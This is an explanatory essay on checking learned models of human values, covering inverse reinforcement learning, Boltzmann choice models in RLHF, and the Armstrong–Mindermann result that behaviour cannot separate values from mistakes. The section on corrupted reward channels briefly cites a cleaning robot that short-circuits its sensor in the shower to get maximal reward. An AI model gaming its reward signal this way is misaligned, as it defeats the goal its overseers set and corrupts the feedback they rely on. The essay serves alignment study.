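# Checking a learned model of human values separately from the psychology used to learn it

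## How values are inferred from behaviour, and what a separate check would be

A value model specifies what a person wants, as inferred from data, usually the person's own choices. Economists build such models when they estimate preferences from purchases. Machine learning researchers do so through inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a goal from behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning's search for behaviour that achieves a given goal. Biologists have used IRL to understand animals, and engineers use it when a goal is easier to demonstrate than to write down. Skalse and Abate (2024) describe both uses in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The reward models that guide the training of large language models are also value models.

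A person's behaviour depends on what she wants, but also on habit, haste, false beliefs and limited memory. Inferring her values from her behaviour therefore requires an assumption about how these other factors affect what she does. If that assumption is wrong, the inferred values may be wrong too, and the error may not be visible because the same assumption helped produce them. Checking the finished value model separately would require a test that doesn't rely on that assumption, if one exists.

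### What goes into the inference

The standard set-up describes a person's circumstances as a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule for which state follows when she takes a given action. For a driver, approaching a junction is a state, turning left is an action, and being on the new road is the next state. A reward function gives a number to each state or action, with higher numbers for what she wants more. Rewards add up over time, usually with later ones counting for less, so the value of an action includes the later rewards it makes possible. A policy describes what she would do in every state.

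IRL aims to recover the reward function from the policy or from a sample of actions. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell formally posed the problem for the simplest case, in which the behaviour is optimal. Even then, more than one reward function fits the behaviour. A reward function that gives zero to everything fits any behaviour, because it makes all policies equally good. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because adding a constant to every reward, or doubling them all, does not change how the person ranks her options.

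People do not act optimally, though, so inferring their values also requires a psychological model, an assumed account of how a person gets from values to actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent this model as a planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes all of the person's rationality and biases. A planner and a reward function are a compatible pair when together they produce exactly the observed policy.

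Suppose the driver leaves the motorway at exit 12 every morning, although exit 11 would get her to the office four minutes sooner. If she always picks the route that best serves her wants, she must like something about exit 12, perhaps a quieter road. If she repeats whichever route she learned first, we can infer very little about what she likes from her choice. She may also wrongly believe that exit 11 is closed, in which case she wants the fastest route and is failing to take it. A year of recordings from the junction would be consistent with all three explanations.

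The same point has a compact statement in probability. To score a candidate reward function $R$, an analyst needs the probability of the observed policy $\pi$ given that reward function, and Armstrong and Mindermann write it as a sum over planners $p$:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

Without the last factor, a judgement about which planners are likely, the left-hand side has no value at all. So the planner cannot wait until after a rough first pass over the data, because there is no first pass without it. (Armstrong and Mindermann go on to prove that, with the planner left open, behaviour rules out no reward function whatever.)

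The researcher chooses which planner to use. Skalse and Abate count three as standard: optimality, Boltzmann rationality (formula below) and maximum causal entropy. The last describes someone who gives up some reward for a strategy that still works if she makes a mistake. For example, she takes a slower direct train because the faster route fails if she misses a connection. Other researchers have built planners for people who dislike risk or overvalue the present. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a person who is still learning what she likes, so her early choices reflect her ignorance as well as her taste.

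Skalse and Abate expect all these models to be misspecified, meaning that the true process is not among the models considered. They point out that a complete account of how preferences become behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science.

### The Boltzmann formula, and its place in language models

The most common choice model in AI alignment, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), is Boltzmann rationality, which takes its name from a distribution in statistical mechanics. A person chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

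$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,v(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\,v(a'))}$$

Here $v(a)$ is the value of option $a$. In a problem with many steps, it is the total reward she can expect if she takes $a$ now and acts optimally afterwards. The number $\beta$ measures how rational she is. At zero she picks at random, and when it is large she picks the best option almost every time. Her errors are random, but worse errors are rarer. With $\beta$ at 1 and two options, she takes the better one 73% of the time if it is worth 1 more than the other, 95% if it is worth 3 more, and 99% if it is worth 5 more.

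With two options the formula has a convenient rearrangement. The log-odds, the natural logarithm of how many times she picks A for each time she picks B, equal $\beta$ times the difference in value:

$$\ln \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta\,\bigl(v(A) - v(B)\bigr)$$

An analyst can count choices and read off a difference in value directly.

Two derivations support the formula. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the classical one from economics, in which the person perceives each option's value plus a random disturbance and chooses the option that looks best. If the disturbances are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a kind of skewed bell curve, this gives exactly the formula. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) instead derives it for a person who settles for options that are, on average, within some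 margin of the best, where a wider margin gives a lower $\beta$. Both derivations model noise, but neither has a term for influences that push the person towards a particular option for reasons unrelated to its value, an omission that will be important below.

Jeon and colleagues also show that a single formula can describe several kinds of behaviour. A person who demonstrates a task to a robot chooses among all the ways she could have done it, a person who compares two recordings chooses between them, and a person who hits the off switch chooses between that and doing nothing. The set of options changes from case to case, and so may the way an option translates into robot behaviour, but the exponential rule stays the same.

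The comparison of two items is the case that matters for language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers fit a reward model to the picks. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the usual reward model from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i$ and

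$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

If each strength is written as the exponential of a score, $p_i = \exp(r_i)$, the result is the Boltzmann formula with two options and $\beta$ equal to 1. A language model's reward model is therefore a value model with a Boltzmann planner inside it, whether or not its builders think they are doing psychology. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out, the comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the scores again have the harmless ambiguity of an added constant.

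Developers can drop the separate reward model and still keep the planner. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a popular method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons. The method's derivation starts from Bradley–Terry and replaces each reward with an expression in the language model's own output probabilities, so it keeps the assumption about how raters choose.

Researchers have made small adjustments to that assumption. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They assumed a 10% chance that a rater answered at random, reasoning that people still make some errors even when one clip is much better than the other.

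In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object that a fixed $\beta$ treats every departure from the raters' real preferences as uniform noise, when many departures are systematic. For example, when told about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, although two things together can't be more probable than one of them alone. A reward model that learns from such answers will score the fallacious answer above the correct one. Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate how likely it is that bias shaped each comparison, and they lower $\beta$ where the estimate is high. This helped in their tests, on data where most of the labels favoured the biased answer. However, their $\beta$ stays between 0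 and 1, so it can reduce a comparison's influence but not reverse it.

### The same choices with the ranking reversed

A small example shows why the difference between muting and reversing matters. A person repeatedly chooses between two options, A and B. A is the default, so she gets it unless she acts, and she keeps it 73% of the time. The odds that she keeps A are about 2.7 to 1, and the log-odds are about 1.0. Setting $\beta$ to 1 fixes the unit of value. If she has no bias, A is then worth about 1.0 more to her than B.

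Now suppose she is biased towards whichever option is pre-selected, and that this bias adds 1.5 to the option's log-odds without reflecting what she wants. The observed 1.0 is then the true difference plus 1.5, so the true difference is −0.5. The same data now imply that B is worth 0.5 more to her than A, which reverses the ranking.

| Assumed psychology | Value of A minus value of B |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | +1.0 |
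| Boltzmann, β = 2 | +0.5 |
| Boltzmann, β = 1, with 10% random answers | +1.1 |
| Boltzmann, β = 1, with a mistaken pull of 1.5 towards the default | −0.5 |

Every row reproduces the 73% exactly. The usual kinds of random error stretch or shrink the gap but never change its sign, while a directional error changes the sign once its pull exceeds 1.0. Much practical work on reward learning has concentrated on the rows where the sign cannot change, but the sign is what matters when somebody acts on the model. An assistant that trusts the top row leaves her with A. If the bottom row is the right one, she loses 0.5 each time. Her regret is this loss, the value forgone by not following the best available policy.

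Real defaults raise a further difficulty, which Goldin and Reck (2020) worked out for pensions in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*. They describe employees as behaving *as if* opting out of the default carried a cost, and they define that cost as whatever size would explain the behaviour. How much of the cost is real depends on why the employee stays with the default. An employee who rationally avoids the hassle of choosing bears all of it, one who overestimates the hassle bears part of it, and one who never thought of choosing bears none. Goldin and Reck argue that choice data can reveal the size of the cost, but not how much of it matters to the employee's welfare.

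In the example, varying which option comes pre-selected would show a pull of 1.5, but it would not show that the pull is a mistake. If switching really involves 1.5 worth of trouble, she is right to stay with A and forgo the extra 0.5 from B, but if the trouble is imaginary, she should have B. Staying with A is better for her if more than a third of the apparent trouble is real.

Goldin and Reck found a much lower threshold in the retirement plan of one American firm. If less than 8% of the apparent cost was real (about $160 for the median employee), the best policy was to make employees choose for themselves. Above that, it was to set the default that the fewest people would opt out of. An earlier study by Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov found that the best default was much the same under several behavioural models. Goldin and Reck reply that this stability depends on excluding policies that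 prompt an active choice. Their reply seems logically right to me, and it means the firm needs to know what share of the apparent cost is real, which its enrolment records do not contain.

A claim such as "the pull is a mistake" is a normative assumption. It determines what counts as the person's values and what counts as error, and it cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

### The easy goal inference problem

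A richer record than one percentage from one situation might separate the mistakes from the values. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, tested this possibility with a thought experiment in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay on the website Arbital. He begins with a plan that many people find attractive: watch what users say and do, infer their preferences, and use those preferences to improve the world, asking questions along the way. He likes the plan, partly because engineers can start on it now. He then imagines that every practical obstacle to it has been removed.

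The "easy goal inference problem" assumes unlimited computing power and the complete human policy, a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find, from that table, any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano judged the problem wide open, and very hard even for a simplified human in a toy universe.

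The table covers what the person in the example does when A is the default, when B is, when neither is, and after a night's sleep, as well as what she says if somebody asks whether the default swayed her. But her answer is just another entry in the table, and deciding whether it is candid and well informed takes a psychological model of how people answer questions about themselves.

Christiano's diagnosis depends on the purpose of the value model. If the purpose is to predict people, a more accurate model is better, and standard machine learning can be used to improve accuracy. But a perfectly accurate model of a person also reproduces the person's mistakes. To do better than people, a system must sometimes depart from what they would have done, and the error model specifies when. It marks some actions as mistakes to discard and keeps the rest as evidence of what the person wanted. This is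 why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair."

Predictive accuracy does not show which parts of a person's behaviour reflect her values and which reflect her psychology. A system that only imitates the person in the example keeps A 73% of the time and does not have to determine whether her tendency to keep the default reflects what she values. A system that chooses on her behalf does have to determine this, and the two readings of her behaviour that disagree about it predict the 73% equally well.

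Christiano says the approach has been good enough in narrow domains, where people act more or less rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He thinks it can work for driving to a destination, for example, but does not expect it to carry over to designing a city or running a company. He suspects that listing the ways people fall short of rationality is no easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour. He also allows that cognitive scientists may one day conclude that the question was never well defined, and he would rather define a person's values through a process of deliberation than search for a hidden reward function.

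However, people routinely infer one another's goals, and do it fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that humans also judge each other irrational, and that these judgements often agree. They conclude that people must share normative assumptions. If so, workable assumptions exist, and the difficulty is in obtaining and testing them.

### Three things a separate check can mean

An independent check on a value model could mean any of three things, which differ greatly in what they can establish.

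The most familiar check is *new data under the same psychology*. The analyst holds back some of the choices, or collects more, and sees whether the model predicts them. These prediction tests can expose a model that has merely memorised its data, and sometimes a psychology too crude to fit what people do. But the same planner is used to infer values from choices and to predict choices from values, so an error in it can cancel out. A thousand more decisions with A as the default would narrow the estimate equally under both readings, around +1.0 under the first and −0.5 under the second, so they would not show which is correct.

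An analyst can also keep *the same data and change the assumed psychology*, as the table above does for a single percentage. Measuring how much a wrong psychology changes the inferred values is a check of this kind. The result is a range, here from +1.1 to −0.5, and how worrying it is depends on which of the psychologies are plausible. Judging that requires outside evidence. For instance, a researcher could estimate how strongly defaults influence people in a task where she already knows what they want, then use that estimate to reinterpret the original choices. Work on learning the psychology from other sources is therefore also part of this kind of check. Several interpretations may remain plausible, and the analyst then has to decide how to act on them.

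The most ambitious check would compare the value model with evidence about the person's values that doesn't depend on any psychology. Two kinds of check aim at this. One measures the same values by a method with different biases, and the other asks people to judge the learned values for themselves. Neither fully succeeds, because the evidence still comes from something a person does. She answers a question, gives a rating, or chooses again after thinking it over, and each of these behaviours reflects her values in its own way and can misrepresent them in its own way. Because B sounds more responsible, for example, she may tell an interviewer that she prefers it. Such checks can still provide evidence that depends on a different psychology from the one behind the original model, and they are more useful the more the two differ. An interview that opens by describing A as her current plan may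 reintroduce the pull of the default.

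## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Like Christiano's thought experiment, the proof by Armstrong and Mindermann gives the analyst the person's complete policy. He also knows exactly how her surroundings respond to each action, and all he lacks is an assumption about her psychology. Their first theorem is that he then knows nothing about her values either. For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that

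$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any policy $\pi$, we can define a planner $p$ that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives, so $\pi$ alone cannot rule out any reward function. For example, a commuter who leaves the motorway at exit 12 may want to reach her office, to avoid it, or to achieve something unrelated, such as raising the price of copper. A planner that always returns "exit 12" is compatible with all of these goals.

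The second half of the theorem matters more for checking a value model. Any planner that could produce the observed policy under some reward function can, trivially, be paired with that reward function to reproduce the policy. So an analyst who assumes the wrong psychology can still find values that fit the behaviour perfectly, provided the psychology is flexible enough, and the perfect fit is not evidence that the assumed psychology is correct.

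Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. One is that a reward function can be rescaled harmlessly. The other comes from seeing a person in too few situations, and watching an optimal agent in every possible environment would remove it. Even then, values could still be confused with mistakes, because a planner can be wrong in every environment. Assuming a particular planner removes this confusion. Skalse and Abate can describe exactly how much ambiguity about the reward remains under each standard planner, but only because they take the planner as given.

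Armstrong and Mindermann see their theorem as an instance of David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is without a further premise.

### What ignorance of the planner can cost

An assistant that cannot learn a person's values might still look for a cautious policy that does tolerably well whatever she turns out to want. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) identified a limit to what such caution can achieve in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They studied robots whose reward signal may be faulty. For example, a cleaning robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the highest possible reading. They asked what the robot can achieve if it assumes nothing about the unknown function that connects the true reward to the reading.

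Their proof works by reversal. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. For every true reward function $R$ there is a reversed one, $1-R$, and a fault that makes the reversed world produce exactly the same readings. The robot can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. Suppose it runs for $t$ steps and earns $G$ in the first world. It then earns $t-G$ in the reversed world. If the best and worst possible totals in the first world are $M$ and $m$, the best possible total in the reversed world is $t-m$. The robot's regret is $M-G$ in the first world and $(t-m)-(t-G)$, which is $G-m$, in the reversed one. Therefore

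$$(M-G) + (G-m) = M-m$$

The two regrets always add up to $M-m$, so the larger is at least half of that. If the best possible total is 9 and the worst is 1, a robot that earns 6 has a regret of 3 in one world and 5 in the other, and no policy can guarantee a regret below 4. $M-m$ is also the largest possible regret in either world. Applying the argument to the world where $M-m$ is largest therefore shows that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the greatest regret possible.

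The cleaning robot gains nothing by leaving the shower to bake cakes, because it can't tell whether the shower reading or the cake reading is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same bound to people. Their planner has the same role as the faulty sensor, because it stands between what a person really wants and what an observer sees.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar theorem with a two-state example. The true reward is 1 in one state and 0 in the other, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable value whichever state has the reward.

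This result is a bound on the worst case. An assistant may still do well, but no choice of policy guarantees that it will. The proof requires only that one reward function and its reverse both remain possible, so excluding other candidates does not improve the bound while that pair remains. If reversals can be excluded, caution becomes useful. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) develops a method that maximises performance under the least favourable reward function still consistent with the data.

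Everitt's group had already proved the bound when Armstrong and Mindermann submitted their paper to the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2018, as one reviewer pointed out. After reading their reply, the reviewer still thought that transferring the result to preferences had taken little work, and advised them to emphasize their argument about simplicity. That advice seems right, because a planner that ignores its input is hardly a psychology, and the natural first response to the theorem is that some general principle should exclude such planners.

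### Why simpler explanations do not help

The natural principle for choosing among hypotheses that fit the same data is Occam's razor. Infinitely many curves pass through any ten points on a graph, and scientists prefer the simple ones. The formal version measures an object's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. An analyst can then give each hypothesis a starting weight that halves with every extra bit in that program. "No free lunch" theorems show that no learning method succeeds without some assumption about the problem, and an assumption of this kind is usually enough.

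Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't rescue the analyst here. They construct three "degenerate" pairs, each compatible with any policy $\pi$ one likes.

| Pair | Planner | Reward function | The commuter, on this reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Follows π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing, and takes exit 12 anyway |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | Wants to take exit 12 for its own sake, and succeeds |
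| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | Wants to do anything but take exit 12, and fails every day |

An assistant that accepted the indifferent pair would have no reason to do anything in particular. One that accepted the anti-greedy pair would obstruct whatever she tried to do. The greedy pair is the most tempting of the three because it describes her as perfectly rational, but an assistant that accepted it would help her do exactly what she already does, including her mistakes. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that systems trained on human behaviour may make this error, classifying irrationalities as values and then optimising for them.

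All three pairs are cheap to write down. Start from the shortest program for any compatible pair, and call that pair $(p^*, R^*)$. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns it into a program for the policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. The greedy planner, for instance, needs only a loop that compares the available actions and keeps the best. So for the indifferent pair, writing $K$ for Kolmogorov complexity and $p_\pi$ for the planner that always returns $\pi$,

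$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p^*, R^*) + c$$

and the same holds for the other two. The constant $c$ covers a handful of instructions, while a program for everything a human being would do in every situation must be enormous.

Every pair of planner and reward function, including the correct one, also has a reversed twin. If $-p$ is the planner that does for any reward function what $p$ would do for its negative, then $-p$ applied to $-R$ gives the same policy as $p$ applied to $R$. Suppose the commuter wants to get to work on time and is a little careless about routes. In the reversed description, she wants to be late but plans so badly that she arrives on time nearly every morning. The two descriptions differ by a pair of minus signs, so simplicity gives the analyst almost no grounds for choosing between them.

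Armstrong and Mindermann argue that counting running time as well as length would not rule out these pairs. The indifferent pair runs as fast as the policy itself. The greedy pair looks slow because its planner must consult the whole policy once for every available action. But it and the remaining pair can be made nearly as fast if the planner may read the reward function's source code, find the policy in it, and run that, though the proof of this is a sketch. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone fails because the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be. Limiting the reward function alone fails because the indifferent pair's reward function is zero, which is the simplest possible. Requiring the planner and reward function to be *equally* complex excludes all three pairs, but someone could get around this by dividing the possible situations into two groups and using the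 indifferent pair in one and the greedy pair in the other.

Machine learning engineers rarely compute program lengths. They use regularisation, which penalises complicated models in more practical ways. When the alignment researcher Rohin Shah introduced Armstrong's early forum version of the result, he cautioned that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to every such penalty. He still took the proof as a hint that the other penalties would fail too.

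### The step that is still a conjecture

The proofs above depend on an assumption about the programming language. Program length varies with the language, and one could design a language in which the correct account of the commuter is the single symbol "0" and every rival is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the theorem to "reasonable" languages, in which the constructions above add at most $c$ to a program's length, for some $c$ that intuitively seems low enough. How to define a reasonable language in general is an old open problem.

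The size of $c$ matters, too. When weights halve with each bit, a hypothesis 3 bits longer than its rival has an eighth of the rival's weight, and one 10 bits longer has about a thousandth. Either gap could count as "comparable complexity". The same reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann objected that the number of pairs within the margin grows exponentially with the constant, and asked for an upper bound on the constant. The revised paper doesn't give one. This seems a minor worry for the reversed twin, because it is hard to think of a usable language in which two minus signs add many bits.

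A larger gap is that the proofs show only that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest. To show that Occam's razor misleads the analyst, they would also have to show that the pair people would call reasonable is more complex than the degenerate pairs. They don't rule out that the shortest way to generate the commuter's behaviour is to write down her actual values and her actual psychology and combine them. If it is, every degenerate pair would have that program inside it, since each contains her policy and this would be the shortest way to write the policy down. Each would then be slightly longer than the reasonable pair, and an analyst who always took the shortest would get the right answer, if only by a few bits.

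Armstrong and Mindermann label the missing step a conjecture and call their arguments for it mostly qualitative. Their first argument is that a reasonable account must contain a lot of detail. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account must include how strong this anchoring bias is for each person and each product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgements of rationality vary in ways that the policy doesn't determine. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, people within one culture disagree about which choice in a famous gambling puzzle is rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Finally, people have long looked for a simple method of turning behaviour into values, and nobody has found one.

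Each of these is weaker evidence for the conjecture than it looks. A reasonable account is certainly complicated, but so is the behaviour, and only their relative complexity matters. The long search is suggestive, but physicists haven't finished their theory either, and few people conclude that simplicity is a bad guide in physics. The whole argument has a parallel there. One could "explain" the history of the universe with an empty starting state and a law that lists every event, and that too would be at most slightly longer than the shortest description of the events. The parallel is imperfect because being able to predict every event would give people most of what they want from physics, while someone who can predict the commuter perfectly still doesn't know whether to send her to exit 11.

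A better version of the argument compares how much information each pair must contain. A reasonable pair determines both what a person does and how far each action falls short of what would serve her best. For the indifferent and greedy pairs the shortfall is always zero, and for the anti-greedy pair it is always 1, so these pairs need no extra information to describe it. A reasonable pair must describe a complicated pattern of shortfalls across nearly every situation in her life. Unless some short program can compute that pattern from her behaviour alone, the reasonable pair has to be longer than the other three. The disagreement is about whether such a program exists. Nobody knows of one, which is decent evidence that there isn't one, but not proof. The reviewer who had called the assumption unjustified found the explanation of it convincing and raised the paper's score.

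Armstrong summarised the result in a short talk by saying that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational", which implies that every decision we have made was the best we could have made. That claim depends on the conjecture, but the problem of the reversed twin does not. Even if the reasonable pair were the shortest of all, its twin would be only a few bits longer. If the difference were 3 bits, the analyst would still assign a one-in-nine probability to her wanting the opposite of everything she wants.

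### Six bidders for one bar of chocolate

*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) makes the same point as the reversed commuters, but with more realistic people. A woman bids for chocolate in a second-price auction. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so her best strategy is to bid exactly what the chocolate is worth to her. The auctioneer describes milk chocolate as "sweet" and dark chocolate as "sour". Before each sale, he also mentions a random number, sometimes high and sometimes low.

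Suppose she bids 7 for milk chocolate after hearing a high number and 5 after a low one, and 5 and 3 for dark chocolate. The obvious explanation is that milk is worth 6 to her and dark is worth 4, and that the number she has just heard shifts her bid up or down by 1. Another is that she enjoys naming prices close to numbers she has recently heard and that this pleasure is worth 1 to her, in which case she makes no mistake.

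The words could also be influencing her. Suppose she values dark chocolate at 6 and the alternative at 4, but the pleasant associations of "sweet" add 2 to any bid and the unpleasant associations of "sour" subtract 2. Her bids would be the same as before. They would also be the same if the words changed how much she enjoys the chocolate, as a label can change the experience of drinking a wine.

| Chocolate she prefers, apart from the words | Effect of the number | Effect of the words |
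|---|---|---|
| Milk | Mistake | None |
| Milk | Real enjoyment | None |
| Dark | Mistake | Mistake |
| Dark | Real enjoyment | Mistake |
| Dark | Mistake | Real enjoyment |
| Dark | Real enjoyment | Real enjoyment |

A friend who wants to bring her an unlabelled bar should choose milk if one of the top two rows is correct and dark if one of the other four is. Picking one row out of six takes a little over two and a half bits of information, and her bids contain none of it. This is a small example of Armstrong's general argument that a person's values and biases together hold more information than her behaviour, so the rest has to come from another source.

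The obvious remedy is another experiment, in which she chooses the number that the auctioneer reads out. If she enjoys matching numbers, she should ask for a low one, so that she can match it and still bid low. If anchoring is a mistake that she knows about, she should ask for the number she was already going to bid, so that it can't distort her bid. If anchoring is a mistake that she doesn't know about, she may pick at random. Because these predictions differ, the experiment seems able to distinguish a preference for matching from a mistake.

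Armstrong replies that the fully rational reading can be made to fit any result. If the bidder asks for the number she was going to bid, we can credit her with one more pleasure, that of naming her true valuation when someone invites her to choose a number. This sounds contrived because we already assume that people want money and treat one pound like another, that they pursue it fairly efficiently, and that they either notice an anchoring effect and remove it or think the number irrelevant. Testing the effect of the words by replacing "sour" with "savoury" would likewise depend on knowing that "savoury" has nicer associations. Armstrong considers these assumptions true, but argues that an AI system doesn't learn them from watching people, so somebody has to put them in.

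This argument is right about where the assumptions come from, but it understates the experiment's value. To fit the results, the account that treats the person as fully rational had to add an extra pleasure to the person's values. In ordinary science, a theory that needs a new patch after every test loses credibility. Armstrong expects the opposite here. He thinks full rationality will look relatively simpler as the number of situations grows, because the reasonable account must describe more and more biases. This is the same conjecture as before. The experiment is worth running if the analyst is willing to state his assumptions about money and words, and its result is as reliable as those assumptions.

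### People read each other's goals all the time

Many people reject the result at first, with good reason, because they can work out what their friends want by watching them. Their friends usually agree with these conclusions, which also help predict what the friends will do next. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, accepts these observations and explains them by evolution. Humans inherit much the same machinery for empathy, and he suspects that it evolved together with our sense of our own goals, so that reading a person's goals and predicting her behaviour became a single skill. The skill feels simple because we already have the machinery, just as "Thor is angry" feels simpler than the equations of electromagnetism, although simulating an angry god would take a far longer program.

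The objection and the theorem are therefore compatible, but the shared machinery makes a value model harder to check. Two observers may agree about what someone wants because they are right or because they have the same machinery, just as two thermometers from one faulty batch can give the same wrong reading. A programmer who builds a clickbait detector has a similar problem. He collects headlines that people click on but don't really want to read, and adjusts the software until its output looks sensible to him. At each step he adds his own judgement of what other people want, though he may think of this as debugging.

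The inherited machinery people use to judge wants also has a limited range. The discussion of *Is my result wrong?*, a forum post on this objection, compares it to chess programs that have learned from masters' games. Such a program may respond badly when its opponent gives away a knight for nothing or sets a crude trap, because no master would play that way against another. Human judgement about wants should likewise be most reliable for ordinary people in ordinary circumstances, where a value model is least needed.

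If we need shared assumptions to separate values from mistakes, perhaps a few obvious ones are enough. In the forum discussion of Armstrong's early version, a commenter described picking up a knife in his kitchen that morning. He could have stabbed himself, but he made a sandwich. Any reward function on which he wanted to stab himself is plainly wrong, and this one observation rules out the reversed twin and many other candidates. He proposed scoring each pair of reward function and psychology by how well it predicts behaviour and by whether the reward function rates what people do above what they don't do, with penalties for complexity.

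Armstrong answered that excluding particular absurdities is easy. The constraint "Humans are not always rational or always anti-rational" rules out several at once. But he thinks that very many wrong accounts are simpler than the right one, and that anyone who adds enough constraints to exclude them all will have written the right one by hand. The commenter replied that a good constraint removes whole regions of candidates, so the share of harmful ones must fall, but neither of them could show how many would be left.

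The commenter is right that simple assumptions help a lot, but his scoring rule has a flaw. The reward function that best satisfies "rate highly whatever people do" is the one in the greedy pair, and only the complexity penalty counts against it. Another commenter, who wanted a simple reward function and an effective planner, noticed that these criteria tend to select goals that are merely useful for many purposes. Someone else asked what it would imply to assume that people serve their values better than chance. If our actions were making a terrible future more likely, for reasons we don't yet understand, the assumption would imply that we wanted that future.

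Common sense of this kind rules out the readings that nobody believed, but an analyst cannot use it to choose between the two readings of the person who usually kept the default, option A. She may like A better, or the default may mislead her, and in both cases she is a recognisable human being who pursues sensible ends fairly well.

### Whether there is a fact to find

Some critics think the problem comes from treating values as a mathematical label with no practical definition. A similar "proof" could show that computers have no files, since files aren't visible in the motion of a computer's electrons. In practice, a file is whatever appears in the file viewer, and values could be defined in a comparable way, for instance as whatever a person's actions promote better than most alternative actions would. This approach is sensible, but people don't agree on an equivalent of the file viewer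 for values, as they do on which program is the file viewer. Choosing one is therefore a normative assumption, and so is deciding which alternative actions were really open to the person.

Armstrong quotes a related point from a commenter called Veedrac. The proof shows that simplicity can't separate a planner and reward function from their negatives, but it doesn't show that simplicity can't separate a physical person who competently pursues good ends from one who incompetently pursues bad ones. Brains have parts, and a description of those parts might favour one account over the other. Armstrong replies that "she has these preferences" is a stance we take towards someone, not a fact about the world. He borrows the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we treat a thing as a rational agent in order to predict it. In value learning, we take the stance to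 find out which preferences to satisfy.

That reply goes further than the theorem, which concerns policies. One can accept the theorem and still believe that the brain contains the answer. The paper's appendix describes a poker player whose decision procedure might reveal motives that her actions conceal. But a complete description of the mechanism doesn't always help. Armstrong's early version describes an agent whose entire program is to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, then press another button until he presses the switch again. The agent may want to press the first button and be coerced by the switch, or it may want to press the second and be freed by the switch. Or the switch may change what it enjoys, in which case it is rational throughout.

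One reader objected that the example leaves out biology: if the switch lowers the agent's evolutionary fitness, then the switch damages it, and the first button is what it really wants. This objection works only if we already measure an agent's good by its fitness, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that human goals certainly differ from evolution's. The same ambiguity arises in real cases. When an advertisement persuades a man to buy a product, he may now want it, or his wants may be unchanged and the advertisement may have manipulated him. A system that only counts purchases will infer that he likes the product in either case.

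### Karl and the principle of charity

Philosophers of language had met this problem by the 1970s. Suppose a speaker of an unknown language assents to a sentence whenever it is raining, and then assents to it on a dry afternoon. The sentence may not mean "it is raining", or he may be mistaken about the weather. His assent depends on both what he means and what he believes, and a listener has no separate access to either. Donald Davidson argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that an interpreter must therefore work out both together. He compared this to decision theory, where a person's choice between two bets depends on both how likely she thinks the outcomes are and how much she wants them. To make the task manageable, the interpreter follows the principle of charity and assumes that the speaker is mostly right by the interpreter's own standards.

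David Lewis extended the problem to desires. *Radical interpretation* (Lewis, 1974) asks how to get from the physical facts about a man called Karl to his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis gives the interpreter far more than a policy, including the mass and charge of every particle in Karl's body, Karl's physical history, and the causal connections among all these facts. Even so, the interpreter needs principles to go beyond the physical facts. One of them, the Rationalization Principle, is that Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of his behaviour as serving his desires. Another, a form of charity that covers desires as well as beliefs, is to attribute to Karl what we would believe and want in his place, given the same basic values and the same way of learning from experience.

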